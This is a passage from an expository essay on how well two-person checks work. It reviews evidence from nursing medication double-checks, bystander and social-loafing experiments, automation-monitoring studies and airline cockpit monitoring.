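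The ratio compares detection with a double-check to detection with a single check, so 1.26 means that, after adjustment, experienced nurses caught 26 percent more errors with a double-check. Nurses with less than five years' experience showed no measurable gain. The trial is the best evidence so far that an independent check can work, but the gain was smaller than two unrelated checks would produce. Nurses checking alone missed 33.7 percent of errors and pairs missed 22.3 percent, whereas two unrelated checks would miss about 11 percent.

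If the first nurse in each pair checked as well as she would have alone, the second must have missed about two thirds of the errors the first one missed. Under Yang and Park's formula, that corresponds to a weight of roughly one half, which THERP classes as high dependence. So the nurses' results were far from independent, even though they followed the rules for an independent check. Some of the planted errors may have been hard for any nurse to catch.

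But the first nurse may have checked less well than she would have alone. The less experienced nurses caught slightly fewer errors with a double-check than without one, though that difference could be chance. If the difference is real, at least one of the two nurses must have checked less well than she would have alone, because shared blind spots can at most cancel the benefit of a second nurse.

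Westbrook's team looked for this directly by comparing how many errors each nurse caught when checking alone and when checking first in a pair. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26 percent more errors when alone. The researchers call this social loafing, which means putting less effort into a task when it is shared. They measured errors caught, not effort, so other explanations are possible, such as nerves about working in front of a colleague. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reviews laboratory experiments that measured effort directly, and these make loafing more plausible.

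In the trial, pairs of nurses caught more planted errors overall than single nurses did. Westbrook writes that nurses were 10 percent less likely to detect the errors "when working in pairs than when checking alone", but this figure presumably refers to individual nurses in the role of first checker. Loafing reduced the benefit of the second check but did not eliminate it for the whole group.

The difference by experience needs to be replicated before anyone bases policy on it, because it comes from dividing 82 nurses into two smaller groups. It is also unclear why experienced nurses gained so much, though they had more room to improve because they caught fewer errors than their junior colleagues when working alone. Westbrook adds that nurses overwhelmingly thought independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward. In the simulation, a double-check added about five minutes to each set of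 drugs.

A trial in French emergency departments found a clearer benefit from a different kind of check. Physicians met regularly to present their patients to one another and hear a colleague's opinion. Their patients had fewer adverse events and near misses combined than patients under usual care. A doctor who presents a case thoroughly primes the listener, but the cross-check may have worked because the listener could disagree about what was wrong with the patient, whereas a nurse confirming a dose mostly chooses between signing and not signing.

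### Hospitals that dropped the requirement

Leah Konwinski and colleagues (2024) evaluated an American paediatric intensive care unit that stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk drugs. Westbrook reports that they monitored 4,417 children over 40 months and found no increase in errors, length of stay or deaths in hospital.

This is reassuring, especially since a lost safeguard should matter most in intensive care, but it doesn't show that the checks had prevented nothing. Deaths from drug errors are rare enough that a small rise among a few thousand children could easily go unnoticed, and other things in a hospital can change over 40 months. Nurses could presumably still ask a colleague to check when they were worried. If so, the unit had switched from compulsory checks to voluntary ones, which were associated with fewer errors in Sydney.

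An outpatient cancer centre in Singapore made the same change after failing to restore the independence of its checks, which staff said had become a "ritualistic chant". The centre recorded six to eight errors a year before the change and four a year after. But those counts came from incident reports, and Westbrook and colleagues thought it difficult to draw clear conclusions from them.

*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes* describes an older, classic study that recorded 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two. The researchers who ran it doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically. Observers in the Sydney study counted more than 700 errors per 1,000 doses that required a check, some 240 times the older study's rate with one nurse. Differences in care could not plausibly explain that gap, so the two studies must have been counting very different things.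 Comparing error rates across studies of double-checking is therefore close to meaningless.

### Which doses deserve a second nurse

In the Sydney study, the second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, not counting the time it took to find her. Westbrook and colleagues estimated that the checks took 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital, costing about A$2.7 million a year. (Westbrook's 2026 article cites the same study for figures of 300 hours a day and $4.5 million, but assumes more than 3,000 doses a day instead of about 1,800.) At 6.4 minutes a check, preventing one error at the rate found in the older study would take roughly 124 hours of a second nurse's time. That would be easily justified to prevent a tenfold overdose of a cancer drug, but not a missed vitamin.

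Both main reviews of the evidence found it weak. Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara concluded in 2012 that there was too little research to say whether double-checking works. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies and rated three of them good. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often staff carried out the checks. None of the 13 studied harm to patients. In a study of 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital for adults, double-checking was associated with less than half the odds of an error, but the researchers did not define "double-check".

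ISMP takes a more favourable view. In 2019 it said there was enough evidence to call a manual independent double-check "worth the time and effort if this strategy is used judiciously". Westbrook and colleagues replied that the evidence did not support even this, and they were right, given the studies published by then. The 2026 trial has since given ISMP some support. It found that independent checks catch more errors overall, but it was a simulation, and nurses thought the time the checks took was unrealistic.

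In practice, both sides want far fewer double-checks than many hospitals require, but they disagree over who should choose which doses to check. ISMP has never recommended checking everything twice, and it ranks checklists and double-checks only fourth among seven kinds of safeguard. Westbrook wants to end mandatory double-checking but keep second checks that nurses ask for.

Hospitals that use a policy to decide which drugs need a double-check tend to include too many. All 82 English policies that Halligan and colleagues analysed require double-checks for controlled drugs such as opioids. Most also require them for intravenous drugs (77 percent), drugs for children (78 percent) and "complex" calculations (78 percent), a term they seldom define. Halligan and colleagues suspect that these lists grow in response to local incidents. For example, after a mistake with an intravenous fluid, a hospital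 might add such fluids to its list without testing whether the extra check prevents further mistakes. The checks may also do more than catch errors. A witness discourages the theft of opioids even if she has been told what is in the syringe, and some nurses find it reassuring to share the responsibility. A hospital that drops a check because it catches few errors could lose these benefits.

When checks are optional, a nurse who is wrong but confident won't ask for one. In Sydney, nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to request an optional check, whereas in the 2026 trial the nurses who benefited from one were the experienced ones. If both findings hold, voluntary checks will mostly happen where they help least. The Dutch nurses' habit of relaxing with familiar drugs raises a similar problem, since drugs as familiar as insulin and heparin can still do serious harm.

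Hospitals could also require double-checks for a single step rather than for every use of a drug. The anaesthesia service at an American children's hospital focused on how staff programmed infusion pumps during scans. Over 24 rounds of small changes, it added a two-person check to the pause that staff already took before each procedure. The share of pump settings verified by two people rose from zero to 90 percent, and staff caught four programming errors before the drug reached a child, without meaningfully delaying procedures. There was no comparison group, and a more careful first person might have caught those four errors alone. But staff did carry out the check, which most hospitals fail to do consistently, and they recorded the errors it caught.

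The same approach would suit dose calculations well. Wrong doses accounted for most of the difference Westbrook and colleagues found with optional checks, and they were the errors nurses in Douglass's simulation most often missed. A hospital could have the second nurse calculate the dose from the original order and enter it before the computer shows her the first nurse's answer. This would not help if the order were wrong, or if both nurses used the same outdated weight for the child.

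## Reduced effort when responsibility is shared

A nurse who must enter her own dose calculation before seeing a colleague's can't copy the colleague's answer. But just knowing that the colleague is also checking may make her less careful. There are at least three possible explanations for this, though people who write about safety often give only one.

Diffusion of responsibility is a weaker sense of personal duty to act because others could act too. A nurse who thinks an infusion looks wrong may keep quiet if three colleagues are standing at the same bed. Social loafing, which the 2026 nursing trial seemed to show, is reduced effort in checking. A nurse may read a label carelessly, and so suspect nothing, because two people will sign the chart and nobody will know which of them was careless. Deliberate reliance is choosing to check less because the other person is reliable. A nurse who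 knows that her colleague hardly ever makes a mistake may decide that a full check would almost never find one, and spend the time on another patient.

If the hospital starts recording what each nurse catches and misses, loafing should mostly disappear, because careless reading would be visible. Diffusion of responsibility should shrink, since a nurse could no longer share the blame for staying silent, though she may still assume that somebody else has spoken up. Reliance should continue, because her colleague is as accurate as before, unless the record has consequences for her. If the hospital also shows her the colleague's excellent record, she has even more reason to rely on that colleague.

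These explanations overlap. Karau and Williams, who pooled 78 studies of loafing in 1993, argue that people work hard on a shared task only to the extent that they expect their effort to produce something they value. That fits both the nurse who relies on an accurate colleague and the one who reads carelessly. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), an experiment on people working with a robot, summarizes when Karau and Williams found more loafing: when nobody could evaluate individual contributions, when the task seemed unimportant, when people expected their partner to do well, and when their work duplicated their partner's. A double-check duplicates work by design, and many nurses trust the colleague they do it with.

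### Bystanders to an emergency

In 1964 a man murdered Kitty Genovese in New York, and newspapers reported that 38 neighbours had watched without helping. Later researchers have questioned that account, but it prompted the best-known experiment on diffusion of responsibility. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, recruited 72 psychology students for what they described as a discussion of personal problems at college. Each student sat alone in a small room and talked over an intercom to other participants, whose voices were actually recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures and, when his turn came again, seemed to have one.

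The intercom carried only the victim's voice at that point, so the student could not find out what anyone else was doing. Darley and Latané measured how long she took to leave the room and report the fit. In the main comparison, they varied how many other people she thought were listening.

| Bystanders, including the student | Students who reported before the fit ended | Average response time | Chance that at least one bystander reports |
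|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column applies a formula from Darley and Latané, 1 − (1 − P)^n, where P is each person's chance of acting and n is the number of bystanders. As the group grew, each student became so much less likely to act that having more bystanders gave the victim no advantage. In the first minute, the victim was worse off with five bystanders than with one. After 45 seconds, a single bystander had helped about half the time, while the calculated chance of help from a group of five was zero. These figures are rough, because the one-bystander and five-bystander conditions had only 13 students each and the formula assumes that bystanders decide separately.

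Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they did not seem indifferent. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help. They suggested three reasons why a bystander might hold back: others share the duty to help, others would share the blame, and somebody may already be helping. The last reason is closer to relying on others than to feeling less duty, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the other two.

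Later studies mostly found the same pattern. *Bystander Effect*, a textbook chapter by Barleben and O'Mahony, describes a 1981 review in which 48 of 56 comparisons showed that people were more likely to help when alone. About 75 percent helped when alone, compared with fewer than 53 percent in groups. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect.

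The effect was weaker when the situation looked dangerous, when the bystanders knew one another, and when the other bystanders were real participants rather than actors told to stay passive. The last two findings are encouraging for double-checks, because the second nurse knows the first and hasn't been told to do nothing. But a wrong dose in a syringe looks much less like an emergency than a fight, so hospitals can't rely on a sense of danger to make people act.

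Evidence from real conflicts is more hopeful. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. In 90.9 percent of them, at least one bystander helped, for example by calming an aggressor or pulling him away. On average, 16 bystanders were present and nearly four of them stepped in. Each additional bystander was associated with 10 percent higher odds that someone would help.

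Philpot and colleagues measured whether anyone helped, not how each person's willingness changed with crowd size. Fewer than a quarter of the bystanders stepped in, and each bystander might have been more likely to help if alone. The footage is therefore compatible with the laboratory result for individuals, but it contradicts the popular conclusion that a crowd makes help less likely. Part of the difference may be that the researchers counted everyone except the two people in conflict as a bystander, including any friends who had come with them.

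People watching a fight can also see whether anybody else has stepped in, but the students on the intercom could not. Two nurses who check a dose separately are more like the students. Unlike the students, though, neither nurse knows whether anything is wrong until she makes the effort to look. We can learn little about that effort from bystander studies, because the emergencies in them are obvious.

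### The Berlin experiments

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), psychologists at the Technische Universität Berlin, measured the effect more directly in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*. They gave 36 people, nearly all students, three tasks modelled on work in the control room of a chemical plant. Participants ordered chemicals, changed coolant, and watched an automated system that diagnosed the state of one reaction chamber after another. To check a diagnosis such as "temperature high", they had to click on two readings. They could also accept the diagnosis without checking it, and the other two tasks gave them a reason to do so.

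Some participants worked alone. Others met a partner who would monitor the same system from the next desk, behind a partition. The experimenters told them that both partners were responsible for the monitoring and that only the pair's combined performance would count. If one partner caught an error, the other would not hear about it.

Over 48 minutes, participants working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, or 78 percent. Those with a partner checked 85, or 59 percent, a quarter fewer. Between them, the two members of a pair checked an average of 125 different diagnoses, not significantly more than one person checked alone. Pairs did better at first, but their advantage almost vanished after about eight minutes. Over time, people working alone checked slightly more and those with partners slightly less.

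Together, the two partners in a pair checked 87 percent of the diagnoses, compared with 78 percent for a person working alone. The difference was not statistically significant, but an experiment this small could easily miss a real gain of that size. Partners did not tend to skip the same diagnoses. Each checked 59 percent, so if their choices were unrelated, they would together have covered 83 percent, slightly less than they did. The loss therefore came from reduced effort, not from overlap. The automation never failed during the experiment, so the results show how often people checked but not how many failures they would have caught.

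Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) also measured how many failures participants detected, in two experiments with a similar mix of tasks. Participants who worked with a partner and expected only the team's performance to count made fewer checks than people working alone and found 25 percent fewer failures. Even combined, the two partners' results were no better than one person's. Participants who had a partner but expected individual feedback after the experiment checked and detected failures about as well as people working alone, and their teams did better than a single person.

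The feedback was due only after the experiment, so it can't have taught anyone to monitor better. Expecting it was enough to improve monitoring, as loafing predicts. Reliance fits less well, because participants had a partner to rely on in both versions, but it isn't ruled out. Someone who would be embarrassed by a poor individual score has a personal reason to check, however good the partner is.

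In the 2016 experiment, neither partner could see the other's results, but both could still hold back, so blinding alone does not prevent loafing. Blinding may help more when people check one after the other. In a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey (*Lean back or lean in?*), two people checked the quality of chemical products in turn. Second checkers who saw that the first person made almost no errors checked less often over time and missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone.

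The researchers call the decline social loafing, but it looks at least as much like reliance on a partner. The second checkers had watched their partner get almost everything right, and they put in less effort as that evidence built up. Blinding would hide the evidence, so it might keep them checking. Individual feedback gives each checker a reason to work even when their partner seems reliable. An organization that uses only one of these remedies may leave the other cause in place.

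Not every experiment has found a loss. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, studied people who evaluate inspection data to find defects in parts, such as those of nuclear plants, without damaging them. First inspectors who believed that somebody would repeat their work put in as much effort as when they worked alone. Second checkers who were told that their predecessor was more experienced did better. Both results contradicted Bertović's hypotheses, and she suggests that limitations of the method may be responsible, or that some people work harder to compensate for a partner. Her result for first inspectors also conflicts with the 2026 nursing trial, in which less experienced nurses caught fewer errors when a colleague would check after them. Blinding the second checker would not prevent that loss, because the first checker would still know that a second check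 would follow.

### Working after a robot

The 2023 robot experiment gives a direct estimate of a conditional miss rate. Forty-two students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The pictures were blurred, and participants moved a small window across each one to bring part of it into focus, so the researchers could record where they looked and for how long. These records did not show how participants decided whether the area in focus contained a fault, which is half of any inspector's task.

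One group worked alone. The other saw red marks around defects and believed that a robotic arm had found them in an earlier inspection, which was in fact staged. In the first 240 pictures, the marks were correct for all 72 defects. In the last 80, five of the 24 defects had no mark.

People who searched the pictures alone found an average of 4.2 of the five defects that the robot missed, while people working with the robot found 3.3. The miss rate on these defects was therefore 15 percent for people working alone and 34 percent for people working with the robot. Together, the robot and its partner still found about 94 of the 96 defects (98 percent), compared with about 80 percent for people working alone. But they missed an average of 1.7 defects, more than double the 0.8 they would have missed if the partner had searched as well as people working alone.

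The evidence for this difference is fairly weak. The reported p-value of .029 matches a test for a difference only in the direction the researchers had predicted. A test for a difference in either direction would give about .07. An earlier experiment, in which people filled gift bags alone, with another person or with a robot, found no difference in how many bags they filled.

It is also unclear whether participants who worked with the robot loafed. They spent as long on each picture as the others and uncovered nearly as much of it. The researchers suspect that these participants looked without paying full attention. The marks may instead have steered them, since after 72 correct marks they could have assumed that an unmarked board had no defect. Hiding the marks until participants had finished would have removed this influence, whichever explanation is right, but participants would then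 have had to search for defects that the robot had already found.

Participants' own accounts don't help to decide. Both groups said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the task. In the 2016 experiment, paired participants reported as much motivation as people working alone, although they checked a quarter less. Darley and Latané's students knew others were listening but said it had made no difference to them. If a hospital asks its nurses whether they check less carefully in pairs, they will probably say no, and may well believe it.

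### When a pair stops being worth it

A second checker can still help even when both people make less effort because they share the task. Suppose that one person working alone catches a share d of failures, and that each member of a pair catches a quarter less, or 0.75d. If their misses are unrelated, the pair catches 1 − (1 − 0.75d)², which equals 1.5d − 0.5625d². This is greater than d only if d is below 8/9, so the pair beats one person working at full effort only when that person would catch fewer than about 89 percent of failures.

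| One person at full effort | Each partner, after losing a quarter | The pair | The pair with no loss of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | 69.8% | 84% |
| 90% | 67.5% | 89.4% | 99% |

If sharing the task cuts each person's detection rate by a quarter, the benefit of a second person depends on how many errors one person would catch alone. When that rate is 60 percent, the second person adds nearly ten percentage points, compared with 24 if both made a full effort. When it is 90 percent, the pair does slightly worse than one person working alone. Losing a quarter of a high detection rate means many more missed errors, and a good checker working alone would leave few for a partner to catch.

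The break-even point depends heavily on how much less each person catches when the work is shared. If each partner catches a tenth less, the pair still catches more errors than one person working alone, unless that person would catch about 99 percent or more. If each catches a third less, that threshold falls to 75 percent. If each catches half as much, the pair never catches more than one person at full effort.

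A second person adds even less when both people tend to miss the same failures. Suppose each person catches 60 percent of failures alone but only 45 percent with a partner. Under what the THERP method for nuclear plants calls high dependence, the second person misses 77.5 percent of the failures the first has missed. Together they catch 57 percent, less than one person would have caught alone. In this example, the second person would still help if there were only lost effort or only dependence, but not with both.

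The nursing trial suggests that reduced effort and overlapping misses can occur together. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73 percent of the errors alone, and roughly 58 percent as first checkers. If both nurses in a pair dropped to 58 percent and their misses were unrelated, they would catch 82 percent between them. Double-checks in the trial caught 67 percent. Reduced effort therefore explains only part of the shortfall, unless the second nurses held back far more than the first ones did. This estimate is rough because it uses results from a small subgroup, but a hospital that restored full effort without addressing overlapping misses would probably see less improvement than it hoped for.

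### Leaving it to someone else on purpose

People can deliberately rely on others without being careless. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a game, the volunteer's dilemma, in which sensible people leave a job undone because each hopes that another will do it. Each of n people decides whether to act without knowing what the others will do. Anyone who acts loses c. If at least one person acts, everybody gains b, which is larger than c. If nobody acts, nobody gains anything.

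Someone on her own always acts, because b − c is better than nothing. With others present, she would prefer one of them to pay the cost. Suppose that everyone behaves in the same way and fails to act with probability q. A person who acts gets b − c for certain. A person who doesn't act gets b unless all of the n − 1 others also fail to act, so on average she gets b(1 − q^(n−1)). If one of these were larger, everyone would switch to it, so the situation is stable only when they are equal:

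b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1))

This simplifies to q^(n−1) = c/b, so each person fails to act with probability (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that all n fail to act is that figure raised to the power n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If the burden of acting is a tenth of the benefit, a person alone always acts. With two people, each fails to act 10 percent of the time, and there is a 1 percent chance that nobody acts. With five, each fails to act 56 percent of the time, and the chance that nobody acts rises to 5.6 percent. As the group grows, that chance approaches 10 percent. The two-person result happens to match the 1 percent miss rate for the two independent heparin nurses, but adding the second nurse lowered the miss rate from 10 percent, while adding a second person here raises the failure rate from zero.

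For a checker, c is the effort of a careful check, and b depends on how often items contain failures. Suppose that a missed failure would be 1,000 times as bad for each of two checkers as the effort of a check. If one item in 100 contains a failure, b is on average ten times c, so c/b is 0.1. Both checkers skip the same 1 percent of items, and one item in 10,000 has a failure that nobody catches. Now suppose that better machinery cuts failures to one item in 500. Then b is only twice c, c/b rises to 0.5, and both checkers skip the same 25 percent of items. One item in 2,000 now has an uncaught failure, which is five times as many as before, even though the machinery fails only a fifth as often.

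Real people are unlikely to behave exactly as the model predicts. It assumes that they care only about the consequences for themselves, that those consequences are the same for everyone, and that a check always finds the failure. It also predicts that larger groups are more likely to do nothing, whereas help became more likely with more bystanders in the footage that Philpot and colleagues studied. But people at a fight can watch one another before deciding, which Diekmann's model doesn't allow. Two monitors separated by a partition come closer to his assumptions.

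The game has other stable outcomes, in which one particular person always acts and the others never do. An organization can produce one of these by naming the person responsible. That ensures one good check, which may be better than two poor ones, but not a second. To get both people to check, the organization has to give each a reason that doesn't depend on the other. Individual feedback can do this if a missed failure counts against the checker who missed it even when her partner catches it. Feedback on the team's result can't, because that result looks the same whether one person checked or both did.

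### Planting things to find

Individual feedback requires knowing what each checker should have found, and in ordinary work nobody knows this for the failures that everyone missed. Airports get around the problem with software that inserts a false image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then shows the screener whether she spotted it. Her employer gets a record of her hits and misses.

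The images also give screeners more reason to look carefully. Without them, a screener may go years without seeing a bomb, so she could reasonably decide a quick glance is enough, especially if other checks follow hers. Suppose one bag in 50 contains a false image, and missing one causes the screener 60 times as much trouble as a careful look, perhaps through extra training or a poor review. On average, a careful look then saves her 1.2 times the trouble it takes, whatever her colleagues do. In the robot experiment, by contrast, participants saw 72 correct marks in a row before there was a missed defect for them to find.

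The best experimental evidence that planted items would keep effort up is indirect. Paired monitors in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* kept up their checks when they expected individual feedback, which planted items make possible. But those monitors were in an experiment, while screeners see false images throughout their working lives and may stop caring about their scores, particularly if the scores have no consequences. An airport could test this by varying how often the images appear and whether screeners get their own results, then measuring how often they detect realistic dummy weapons in real bags. Better detection of false images alone would not be convincing, because screeners could have learned what those images look like.

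Planted items could also show an employer how often the second checker misses items that the first checker missed, which can't be calculated from separate scores for each checker. But if all the fake bombs come from one library, screeners may become good at finding those and share a weakness at finding anything else, much as separately written programs can keep the same obscure faults after testing has removed the rest.

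Hospitals could plant wrong orders for fictitious patients in a pharmacy's checking queue, where a computer could block the drug before anyone prepared it. Planting wrong doses on a ward would be unsafe, so hospitals would have to study bedside checks in simulations, where nurses know that somebody is watching.

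## Two-person checks in cockpits and control rooms

Airline pilots know that a voice recorder is always running in the cockpit. After an accident, investigators can use the recording to check what each pilot said and failed to say.

The pilot flying controls the aircraft, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring reads out most of the checklists and keeps track of the instruments, the aircraft's path and the other pilot's actions. The captain and first officer commonly swap these roles from one flight to the next, though the captain stays in command in either role.

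Monitoring involves three jobs. Checking means comparing a setting with what it should be. On a landing checklist, for example, the pilot monitoring reads out "landing gear", the pilot flying looks at the indicator lights and answers "down, three green", and the pilot monitoring looks too. A callout is a statement that the rules require at a set point, such as "1,000 feet to go" before the aircraft levels off, or "unstable" when it is coming in to land too fast. Challenging means telling a colleague he is making a mistake.

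A pilot can do the first job well and still fail at the third. A nurse who thinks a dose is wrong can keep the infusion from starting by refusing to sign, but a first officer who thinks the captain should abandon a landing usually has to persuade the captain while the aircraft keeps descending.

### What accident reports can show

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents in the United States. Its 1994 report, *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers*, covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which investigators had named the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. Of the 302 errors the report lists, 70 were failures by one crew member to notice or challenge another's mistake. At least one such failure occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents (84 percent).

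In 53 of these 70 failures, the crew member let pass an error that investigators had named as a cause of the accident. In one takeoff accident, the first officer had not extended the flaps, which help the wings lift the aircraft at low speed. He gave the wrong answer to the checklist item on flaps, and the captain didn't verify their position.

Crews were especially likely to let bad tactical decisions go unchallenged. These decisions, such as continuing an approach when the pilot should have climbed away and tried again, made up 22 percent of the original errors but 40 percent of the unchallenged ones. Procedural slips made up almost a third of the original errors but only about a sixth of the unchallenged ones. The NTSB suggests that a captain's failure to act is hard to challenge because no single moment calls for an objection. The first officer may hope that the captain is about to act,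 and may worry that speaking up will seem to challenge the captain's authority. A third crew member didn't always help. On one flight that was running out of fuel, the captain kept circling, and both the first officer and the flight engineer raised their concerns too late.

The study includes only accidents, not flights on which a colleague caught the error in time, so the 84 percent figure doesn't mean that monitoring usually fails. If pilots made 1,000 dangerous errors in a year and their colleagues caught 990, any accidents would come from the other ten, and each would include a monitoring failure. If colleagues caught only 500, there would be more accidents, but each would still include a monitoring failure. The records also couldn't show whether a silent crew member had missed the error or had noticed it and said nothing.

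The captain was flying in more than 80 percent of the accidents, compared with about half of ordinary flights. This could be because first officers monitor captains less effectively than captains monitor them, but captains may also choose to fly when conditions are difficult. The NTSB drew no conclusion from the difference.

### Sixty ordinary flights

Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, studied flights that ended normally. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit's spare seat on 60 flights at three airlines and recorded every departure from the airline's procedures that he could see, however small. He counted 899, an average of 15 per flight. Pilots had many opportunities to deviate, since one airline's checklists alone contained 197 items to read out or answer. Dismukes and Berman think pilots deviated on well under 1 percent of these opportunities.

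| Type of deviation | Number seen | Share that somebody corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Flying and operating the aircraft | 314 | 35% |
| Using checklists | 194 | 14% |
| Monitoring | 391 | 6% |
| All | 899 | 18% |

The other pilot made 63 percent of the corrections. The rest came from the pilot who had made the mistake or from someone else, such as an air traffic controller. So the other pilot corrected only about 11 percent of all deviations.

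Many of the checklist deviations removed a second check while seeming to leave it in place. Pilots normally set a group of switches from memory and then use the checklist to verify the most important ones. In 48 cases, they skipped the first step and set the switches as they read the list, which left one pass instead of two. In another 43, a pilot answered without looking, answered before looking, or said an item was set correctly when it wasn't.

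Dismukes and Berman suggest that a pilot may remember setting a switch a moment ago, or confuse this flight with an earlier one. A pilot may also look straight at a wrong setting and see the expected one. This resembles a nurse's primed check, except that the pilot's own memory creates the expectation. In 2005 the crew of a Helios Airways 737 failed to notice, during preflight preparations and again on two checklists, that the cabin pressure control was on manual. Both pilots apparently passed out from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people on board died when the aircraft later ran out of fuel. The three checks gave little protection because the same people looked at the same panel each time and presumably expected it to be right.

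The most common monitoring lapse involved the "1,000 feet to go" call, which pilots missed or made late about a third of the time. A chime sounds at the same point, and pilots often spoke only after hearing it. The call is meant to check the automation. If somebody has set the automation incorrectly, the chime may not sound, and a pilot who has learned to wait for it will also stay silent.

### How much did the missed errors matter?

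An 18 percent correction rate doesn't mean that crews missed 82 percent of dangerous errors. Dismukes and Berman traced the consequences on 31 of the flights and found that 89 percent of deviations had no visible effect beyond weakening a safeguard. In simulator studies they cite, the most common reason pilots gave for not challenging an error was that they had seen it and thought it too minor to mention.

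Pilots also corrected mistakes more often when the effects were visible. Someone corrected 14 of 18 errors on the panel that controls the autopilot, but only one of 113 skipped verifications, which usually have no visible effect. An earlier programme of cockpit observations found that crews caught 36 percent of errors, and a simulator study found 63 percent. Dismukes and Berman think their own figure is lower partly because they counted trivial deviations.

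The landings are more worrying. On 11 of the 60 flights, the aircraft was at some point outside the airline's limits for a stable approach, and monitoring pilots left out required callouts. Two crews corrected the problem in time and one abandoned the landing. The other eight should have abandoned theirs too, but they continued and landed without an accident. Dismukes and Berman warn that such successes can distort a pilot's judgement of the risk. At least some of the monitoring pilots must have known that the approach was unstable, and they may have assumed that the pilot flying knew it too.

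Seniority made a large difference. Captains caught 27.9 percent of first officers' deviations when monitoring, while first officers caught 12.1 percent of captains'. The observations don't show whether the monitoring pilot failed to notice a deviation or noticed it and said nothing, and captains may be better at spotting mistakes. But in the simulator studies, first officers tended to hint at a problem where captains gave an order, and they were less likely to challenge an error if doing so would embarrass the captain. Junior nurses in New Zealand described a similar reluctance to question senior colleagues.

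None of this contradicts the 1% rule, which assumes that a second pilot will nearly always take over from an incapacitated colleague. A first officer can easily notice that a captain is unconscious and can take over without causing offence. But the rule is no reason to expect that a first officer will correct a captain who is awake and wrong.

Familiarity seems to help pilots. In Dismukes and Berman's study, crews on their first day together averaged 18.6 deviations per flight, compared with 13.9 for other crews. Seven of the 16 accidents for which the NTSB had the information happened on the crew's first flight together, compared with eight of 56 ordinary flights in Dismukes and Berman's study. The comparison is loose, because the two samples are more than 14 years apart and the accident figure covers fewer than half of the 37 accidents, but it still suggests that cockpits are safer when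 pilots know each other. In one Australian hospital, however, nurses who had more confidence in their colleagues double-checked less. Both could be true if familiarity makes it easier to speak up but also makes checking seem less necessary.

This study of double-checking had only one observer, Berman, so nobody could test whether a second observer would have recorded the same things. He used the direction of the pilots' heads to judge whether they were looking at a switch, and he was sometimes too busy taking notes to see everything. The crews also knew he was there, which probably made them more careful than usual.

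### When both pilots rely on the same computer

Two pilots can also fail together because the same machine misleads them both. Automation bias is the habit of relying on an automated aid instead of looking for oneself. It can lead people to miss a problem because the aid didn't report it, or to follow a wrong instruction from the aid despite evidence against it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each worked alone on a simple flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters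 had warned the students that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always accurate.

Students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, or 3 percent. Students with the aid missed 2.44, or 41 percent. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, even though they could have caught each error by glancing at a gauge or the map.

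Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An airline that looked only at total errors would reasonably install it. But if the airline had tested its pilots without the aid and found a miss rate of 3 percent, it would badly overestimate how often they would catch the aid's failures. The gap between expected and actual performance is even wider than in the experiment with the circuit-board robot.

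Skitka (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong automated instructions and to miss events that the automation failed to announce. Training about automation bias reduced the first kind of error but not the second. This is plausible, because a trained person can verify an instruction but has no prompt to look for an unannounced event. Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues also tested professional pilots, and automation bias persisted in crews despite improved displays and explicit training to verify what the automation reported.

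If two people each missed 41 percent of unannounced events and their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same event only 17 percent of the time. A crew that does no better than one person misses far more than that. Each member may have left the gauges to the other, as the paired monitors in Berlin seem to have done. Or both may have taken the aid's silence to mean that nothing was wrong. In the second case, hiding one pilot's answer from the other would not help, because both would still be relying on the aid. At least one of them would have to examine the gauges before seeing what the aid reported.

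This evidence has limits. Students pressing buttons have less at stake than pilots with passengers, and an experiment that finds no difference between crews and individuals may have been too small to detect a modest one. The study of pilots weakens the first objection but not the second.

### Teaching crews to speak up

Aviation's main response to these problems has been crew resource management (CRM), which trains crews to use everything and everyone available, including colleagues who disagree. Shively, Lachter and colleagues trace it to a series of airline accidents that investigators blamed on the crew. The training was at first only for cockpit crews, but airlines later extended it to cabin crew and ground staff, and hospitals have adopted it too.

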